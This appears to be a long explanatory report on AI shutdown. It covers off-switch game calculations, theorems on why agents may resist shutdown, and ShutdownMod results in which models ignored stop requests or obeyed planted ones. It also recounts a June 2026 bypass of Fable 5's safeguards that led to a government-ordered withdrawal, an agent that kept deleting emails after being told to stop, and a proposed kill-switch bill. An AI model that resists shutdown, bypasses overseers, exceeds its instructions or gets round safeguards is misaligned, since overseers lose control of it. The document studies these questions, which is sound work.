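Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent plans ahead to pay as many invoices as possible this month. If somebody turns it off tomorrow, it pays no more invoices, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher, and so does one that makes the switch harder to reach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to an agent that sorts email or looks for a cancer drug.

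*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates a more formal version of the argument with a small virtual world, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms, where it has further choices, or shut down for good, after which it has none. Suppose an agent could end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being off, and the one it values most is chosen at random. The chance that it values being off most is only one in ten.

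Nobody picks an agent's goals at random, though. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes a theorem that makes a similar assumption, that an agent in a new situation is equally likely to have any goal consistent with its training. He replies that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either, even if it has never encountered one. He also points out that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that one of these may outweigh the benefit of staying on. The argument that agents have reason to avoid being stopped is therefore strongest for a planner with a single goal. For an agent trained to follow instructions, it shows some reason to stay on, but not that this reason outweighs the agent's other goals.

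That pressure matters most when people plan to use the switch late. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that almost certainly doesn't know that anyone could turn it off and couldn't prevent it anyway. An agent with broader abilities might know about the switch and be able to stop people from using it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that if people wait to shut a system down until it proves dangerously capable, it may by then be able to prevent the shutdown.

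A high threshold has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it gives an agent more time to interfere. This favors stopping early, but early stops are more often false, and false stops can give an agent a reason to avoid the switch.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The agent is considering an action and has three choices. It can act without consulting the human, turn itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the agent off.

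Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. A faultless overseer would allow the action if it were good and stop it if it were bad, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The agent does better by not disabling the switch, because the overseer prevents mistakes that the agent can't recognize.

Now suppose the overseer wrongly stops good actions at rate f. Deferring is then worth 9(1 − f), and it beats acting at once only if

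9(1 − f) > 7, or f < 2/9.

The agent therefore has reason to bypass the switch if the overseer stops more than about 22 percent of good actions. If the overseer also misses bad actions at rate m, deferring is worth 9(1 − f) − 2m. The table applies this formula to the first monitor from the discussion of thresholds, treating it as the overseer.

| Stop actions that score above | Good actions stopped | Bad actions missed | Value of deferring (acting at once is worth 7) |
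| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| 30 | 16% | 2% | 7.5 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 16% | 8.5 |
| 50 | 0.13% | 50% | 8.0 |
| 60 | 0.003% | 84% | 7.3 |

Avoiding the switch is worthwhile for an agent only at the most sensitive setting. A monitor that misses nearly everything protects nobody, but an agent loses almost nothing by accepting it. Each false stop, however, prevents the agent from doing something it was right to do. An oversensitive switch therefore weakens the agent's reason to accept it, even if the people who set it prefer too many stops to too few.

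The agent also has less reason to defer when it is more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring to a faultless overseer is worth 9.9. It therefore does better to bypass any overseer who wrongly stops more than 2 percent of good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no doubt about what the human wants should defer only if the human never makes a mistake.

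A stop also has to carry information. If the overseer pressed the button at random half the time, deferring would be worth 3.5, and the agent would have no reason to accept the stop. In the model, the agent's reason to defer depends on the error rate it expects. A long record of unexplained false stops could raise that expected rate, so explaining a stop may help, at least for agents that learn from the explanation.

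### How much the result depends on

One objection is that real overseers make mistakes and real agents may be overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept much of this. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that has no idea what people want can't do much for them. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

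*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a small error rate in a person's answers can give a robot reason not to defer to her. In one example, a robot assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time, perhaps because the robot mishears her or she is fooling herself, the robot does better by not asking.

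One reply is that an agent should sometimes overrule a person who is mistaken. Neth agrees that this can be rational, but only if the agent started with sensible beliefs about what people want. The game was supposed to keep people safe without designers having to get those beliefs right. Another reply is that agents might still defer in almost every case. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals too often for anyone to assume failures would be rare.

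The result can also fail when the overseer is perfectly rational but lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. The four combinations are equally likely.

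| User's system | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better, at 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

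Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the agent in their game can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch, learn the answer and then decide for itself.

Given these objections, the game can't guarantee that an agent will defer, but it is still useful for showing which changes strengthen or weaken the reason to defer. Its fit to today's agents is less certain. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to calculating expected values.

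### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to change what the agent gains from staying on. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues analyzed utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's goal so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. If an agent expects to score 100 by carrying on and 0 if it is shut down, the designer gives it 100 for a shutdown too, so it gains nothing by preventing one.

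The correction has to change with the agent's prospects. If the credit stays at 100, the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown when its prospects rise to 120, and a reason to get itself shut down when they fall to 80. Even a perfect correction only removes the agent's reason to interfere and doesn't give it a reason to help. An indifferent agent would leave a broken button unrepaired if fixing it took any effort. As Thorstad recounts, Soares and colleagues had wanted agents that tend to repair their own safety measures.

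Safely interruptible learning, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016, deals with what an agent learns from being stopped repeatedly. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on one route and 8 on another, but people halt it on the first route half the time, and it then earns nothing. A robot that learns from its average earnings will value the first route at 5 and avoid it, along with the people who stop it there. Some learning methods can instead estimate what each route would earn without interruptions, so a robot using one of them still values the first route at 10 and doesn't learn from the stops to avoid it.

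Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this result requires limits on how often people interrupt, and that it answers a different question from theirs. It shows that interruptions can be kept from distorting what the agent learns, but not that a planner that already understands the switch will leave it alone.

Designers could also penalize disobedience, but an agent that loses 1,000 points for disobeying a stop will still disobey for a task worth 1,001. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of values can make disobedience always unacceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. Instead, the designer has to rank plans by obedience first and let the task decide only between equally obedient ones. An agent that followed this ranking literally would give up any amount of useful work to avoid the smallest chance of disobeying,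 so it would be hard to make useful.

Some researchers have sought proofs for agents that act over many steps. Lee and colleagues cite Nayebi's 2025 work as an example of a provable design with a finite horizon, which covers a limited number of steps. The limit matters for an agent that runs for months. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of interference is below one in a million at each step. Over 1,000 steps the total chance is below 0.1 percent, but over a million steps the proof guarantees nothing. A company could restart the agent before it reaches the limit, as long as nothing the agent has set up carries over into the next run.

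### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its job well. He proves three theorems that show why these requirements are difficult to meet together.

Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers one outcome of the button being pressed or not pressed over the other will try to bring about the one it prefers. The theorem applies to agents whose preferences meet six conditions, including that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button and that it prefers a better chance of a better outcome. To be safe, an agent has to violate at least one condition or have no preference about whether the button is pressed.

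According to the second theorem, a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find zero to five in either a short run or a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the rest, it has a reason to influence how long it runs.

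The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 later. But such an agent would also be willing to give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

Developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts they could tell whether the aversion was general enough. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and still mislead the person about to press it. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

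Thorstad objects that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent can take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and if it respects human wishes, it has a further reason to comply. This is a good answer when a person makes the request and explains it, but it is less helpful for an automatic stop, which may give no explanation. For example, when Hugging Face locked out its attackers in July, one agent took the errors as a sign that the service was overloaded and waited to try again.

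Thornley sees a possible solution in agents with incomplete preferences, which may neither prefer one of two outcomes nor regard them as equally good. If an agent is indifferent between a shorter run and a longer one, one extra fact in the longer run is enough to make it prefer that run. If its preferences between the two runs are incomplete, the extra fact needn't change anything, so the agent can prefer to do well in each run without having a preference about how long the run lasts.

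Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents along these lines to collect coins in simple grid games, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer games while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that they keep choosing at random no matter how many more coins the longer game offers. This would be a serious drawback in an agent that often had to choose between finishing early and continuing, but a smaller one if its owner decided how long it ran.

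### Giving the system the goal of being shut down

Conitzer develops a stranger idea, which others had proposed before him. The system's main goal would be to get itself shut down and, failing that, to do useful work. Its designers would put an off button outside a deliberately weak inner sandbox but inside a much stronger outer one. Any ability that worried them should also make it easy for the system to escape the inner sandbox. If they feared unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a website that shut the system down as soon as it visited.

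Thornley's conditions forbid an agent to cause its own shutdown, but Conitzer deliberately uses an agent's tendency to shut itself down as a safety measure. A system too weak to reach the shutdown button would do its work, while one more capable than expected would press the button before doing anything else.

He names several dangers:

- The system might shut itself down in a destructive way (his extreme case is blowing up the world).
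- It might first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off.
- It might delay while it rearranges the world to improve its chances.
- People might come to depend on it, only for it to find a way to the button years later.

After a shutdown, the agent's owners might make the button harder to reach and try again, which would defeat the purpose of having one.

Conitzer says a proof of safety would have to assume that systems become able to escape the inner sandbox before they become dangerous. Developers must also test a system that can escape but is not yet dangerous before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop. The last assumption looks especially doubtful for a company with competitors. Conitzer suggests using the idea as one tool among others, added to a system that developers have already tried to make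 safe.

### How recent models respond to a stop

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Thorstad cautions that the most thorough of the earlier studies involved a single task with nothing harmful at stake. When researchers at Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions, the models stopped interfering.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. The researchers inserted a stop request into records of partly finished programming and computer tasks and asked each model to respond. In the main test, the model could check a digital signature to confirm the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives the results for command-line tasks, where failures were most common. Its last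 column covers trials in which they hid an unauthorized stop request in data the model was reading, so stopping was the mistake.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
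| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With the check available, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 almost always stopped. Without it, Fable 5 failed to comply in nearly a quarter of cases but was hard to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually complied, but it also obeyed most of the planted requests. A model that can't tell who is asking has to risk either ignoring real requests to stop or obeying fake ones. The test didn't include Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. It measured whether models agree to stop, which is easier to test than whether they would disable a switch.

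Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every failure. In sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work first, though Biyani and colleagues warn that such explanations don't establish why a model behaved as it did. But with the signature check available, models failed least often on all three sets of tasks when the request said that the team had canceled the task and wouldn't use the changes. One would expect this if models carried on partly because their work was unfinished, since a canceled task leaves nothing to finish.

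## The government-ordered withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The company that runs a model can withdraw it from all users, no matter how the model responds to a request to stop. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to. Officials thought they were dealing with an emergency, but Anthropic thought the officials had misunderstood a minor finding.

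### From release to withdrawal in three days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers that block risky requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

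Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order on cooperation between AI companies and the government. The order included no mechanism for stopping a release, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) points out.

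Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

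On June 12, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

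### The 90-minute deadline

According to several accounts, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. The timeline of June 12 clarifies what that deadline was.

| Eastern time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5 | An official, to Axios |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take down both models | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
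| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

The 90-minute deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived and more than seven hours before the models went offline. So the demand was made by phone, and Anthropic didn't meet it. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter. That doesn't fit the timing, and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

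The 90-minute figure seems to come from Anthropic's side, although the company didn't mention it in either of its public statements. The two sides also disagree about the hours before the call. Herrera and Nolan's source says officials gave no sign before the warning that they saw Fable 5 as a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with hours of talks that morning.

### What the bypass showed

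David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, gave the government's side. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious way around the safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

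Anthropic said on June 12 that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm.

Anthropic's June 30 account, unlike its first statement, said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could do the same, including GPT-5.5 and its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in this result, but it had also shown Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what was in it.

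If Anthropic's comparison is right, the finding gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the comparison doesn't show how much more someone could have obtained by developing the technique further. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's because they restrict more powerful capabilities.

Anthropic replied that it had planned for small gaps by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It said Amazon's finding fell within this safety margin. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is fairly good evidence that no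 universal jailbreak was easy to find, but Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

### A threshold nobody had written down

No published rule stated how serious a bypass had to be before the government would stop a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass was enough, the same standard would halt all new releases by leading developers, since none of them can make a model that resists every bypass attempt.

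Officials seem to have had a narrower test in mind. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. On that view, a bypass justified a stop only if the model was as capable as Mythos. This answers Anthropic's point about the rest of the industry, but it leaves open how good Fable 5's safeguards had to be. Officials at one stage wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, but they later accepted less.

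Officials may also have required less evidence because they already distrusted the company. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organizations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

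A lower threshold is reasonable for a company that has been careless about who uses its models, because misuse is then more likely. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would not be a good reason to lower it. A White House official told Axios that the dispute was completely unrelated. However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes that it could look like part of a campaign to punish Anthropic.

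Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on June 12. The draft does not yet set a score at which anyone should withdraw a model.

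### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Bloomberg published the letter containing the order on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but Perez describes the order as unpublished and relies on Anthropic's statement and a New York Times report for its contents. Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person in the world.

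The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable 5. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting people use cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

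The government's best argument may be that access to a model can leak its technology. A foreign developer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that export rules treat ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled version doesn't, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

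Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal authority for the order was at least plausible, because the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

The procedure was fast partly because it involved few people. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another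 part of the department.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned. Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills would now create such a power. Kessler told the committee that companies know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process, which puts considerable pressure on them to follow it.

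### A stop much broader than the problem

Amazon had found a weakness in one model's safeguards, but Lutnick's order covered two models and applied to everyone in the world who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which users those were, it withdrew the models from Americans too. A company that could identify those users could have withdrawn the models from them alone.

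The order also included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted organizations. A way around Fable 5's classifiers made little difference to those organizations, so the weakness doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A more likely reason is that officials worried one of them had ties to China.

Rozenshtein also warns that export controls could keep some of Anthropic's own researchers from fixing the problems that worried the government. In The Irish Times, Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allies when they should have been using the models for cyber defense.

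Anthropic eventually repaired the classifier, which was a narrower option. Sacks says officials offered that option before the order and Anthropic turned it down. But if the first clear demand was a phone call giving Anthropic 90 minutes, it could not realistically have trained and tested a new classifier in time, though it might have managed a brief pause.

### The return in stages

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained under the controls. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense because the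 government had approved each organization that could use it.

By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old ones too, this is awkward for the government, because Kessler had cited CAISI when asked who assessed the risk. Strong safeguards could still have been too weak for a model this capable.

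The conditions for the return were vague. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. After the June 26 letter, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed those concerns. According to Spencer Fane, the final letter listed three commitments: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". He didn't define those circumstances or provide for a hearing or appeal.

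### What the withdrawal cost users

There is no public estimate of the total cost. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they may not all have relied on it. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and customers could go back to older Claude models. Legion nevertheless argued in a lawsuit that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

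The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because its users were using it to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber defenses of US allies, and Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Neither outlet cites an attack that succeeded because the model was unavailable.

Customers may also have had trouble recovering their losses. Spencer Fane points out that service contracts often provide credits for short outages and a right to cancel after long ones, and that the 18-day suspension fell between the two.

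### Whether it was a false stop

Whether there was a real emergency depends on whether attackers were using the bypass, or soon would have been, to do harm they couldn't have done with another model. Anthropic knew of no harm, but a careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for three days. The lack of a known disaster since then proves little, because the models were offline for 18 days and Fable 5 came back with a better classifier. The government hasn't published its risk assessment, and officials may have had intelligence that they couldn't share.

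The order could also have been reasonable even if there turned out to be no emergency. Suppose, for illustration, that the withdrawal cost $500 million in total and could have prevented a $50 billion attack. Under the cost rule for thresholds, the withdrawal was worthwhile if the chance of such an attack was above about 1 percent. But if attackers could have done nearly all the same damage with GPT-5.5, the withdrawal might have prevented only $100 million of it. It would then have cost more than it saved, even if an attack was certain.

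Whether the withdrawal was a false stop depends mainly on whether the bypass gave access to capabilities that only a Mythos-level model has. The public evidence suggests that it didn't, so a false stop is more likely than not. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government's assessment could change this conclusion.

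## What laws and bills require

In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to rely on export law to get two Anthropic models withdrawn. Anthropic could switch the models off for everyone but couldn't exclude only foreign users, and no rule set how much evidence the department needed. A law written for AI emergencies could address these problems by requiring companies to be technically able to stop their systems, giving an official or a court the power to order a stop, and setting the evidence required for an order.

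A law can require a means of stopping a machine without specifying when to use it. Perez cites an 1893 statute in which Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, so that a train's engineer "can control its speed". The statute left the engineer to judge when the train should stop.

A government can also get a company to hold back a model without having the legal power to require it. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked it to. Perez reports that the company complied under protest and that the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. The executive order the president signed earlier that month expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

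### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is meant to do all three. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at prevailing US cloud prices. Because the limit is in dollars, the amount of computing power it allows changes with prices. If cloud prices fell by 40 percent, computing power that costs $150 million today would cost $90 million, and a system developed with it would fall under the limit. Stock exchanges had a similar problem when they set their first trading halts in index points. The Secretary would have to update the bill's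 definition every year, which could correct for price changes.

A company has duties under the bill only if it meets three conditions. It must operate such a system or a product built on one, offer the technology to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These conditions cover the largest developers and probably the big cloud companies that host their models. The furniture wholesaler has no duties even if its invoice agent runs on a covered model, because it earns its money from furniture.

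The revenue condition is based on the previous year's revenue, so it can miss a newcomer. A start-up that earned nothing in 2026 and released a very capable model in January 2027 would have no duties until 2028 at the earliest. An established company might argue that its newest model is also exempt, since the bill counts revenue "from such technology" and a new model had none the year before. The drafters presumably meant to count all of a company's covered models together. It would be worth stating this in the bill, because the government may want to act on a new model, as it did when Fable 5 was only three days old.

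Lieu has said that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models. But the Secretary updates the definitions each year, and one of the factors the Secretary considers is how developers make their models' weights available, so a later rule could try to cover some open-weight models.

### What the companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain four technical capacities:

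- to stop the model from processing requests
- to end users' access to it
- to suspend access for one account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- to shut the system down

Suspending one account causes far less collateral damage than the other three options, but the company has to know which account to suspend. The bill doesn't require companies to know who their users are, so it wouldn't have helped Anthropic separate foreign users from Americans in June.

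The House bill also sets no time limit for a stop and requires no drills. The department would check whether a stop had worked only after the company confirmed that it had carried out an emergency order, so a company could discover during an emergency that its switch was broken. The Secretary could add either requirement to the compulsory rule. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but they aren't due until 90 days after the deadline for the rule.

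The Secretary must also consider requiring a graded response when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a serious incident. The measures include slowing the model down, restricting who can use it, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Moving the work to a backup would help an accountancy practice or hospital that loses its model. The Secretary must take into account that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

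But the Secretary only has to consider this framework, and could decide against it. The framework would also require a company to be *able* to take certain measures when it sees a credible risk, but doesn't clearly oblige the company to take them.

### When the government could order a stop

The emergency power has a different trigger. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order a company to act if a covered incident "has occurred". Any one of four events counts:

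- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behavior that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hiding an ability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

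The bill's examples of lost control include a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission and a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The four events don't count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning exercises in which people probe a system for weaknesses.

One of these events must involve a disaster, but the others need not involve any harm. The table applies the definition to the cases described earlier, assuming the companies involved are large enough for the bill to cover them.

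| Case | Could the Secretary order a stop? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Probably not | Researchers had found a weakness, but nobody had shown any harm, and the model hadn't hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own |
| The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Open to dispute | The agents did things OpenAI never intended, but they did them during a test |
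| The deletion of Yue's emails, February 2026 | Possibly | The agent kept deleting after its user told it to stop |
| The nine forged notices | Probably not | The invoice agent was trying to pay suppliers, as its owner intended, and the loss is far below $100 million |

The bill's sponsors complain in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and they state that their bill addresses the problems behind both the June and July incidents. But the emergency power probably wouldn't have been available in June. Whether it would have been available in July is less clear, because the bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the attack no longer counted as red-teaming once the agents had left that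 environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. Congress could easily settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

Supporters also describe the power as broader than it is. The sponsors' announcement refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in it that the government could act when a system poses a credible risk of such harm. In the bill, though, "credible risk" applies only to the graded measures that companies might have to build. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power more narrowly, saying that the department could order a shutdown in certain emergency situations.

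### What the two triggers mean for false and missed stops

Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary can order a model withdrawn only after a covered incident has occurred. In the earlier illustration of a possible $50 billion attack, withdrawing the model was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above about 1 percent. Without a prior incident, the Secretary couldn't order the withdrawal even if the chance were 90 percent. The power therefore can't prevent a catastrophe that is itself the first covered incident.

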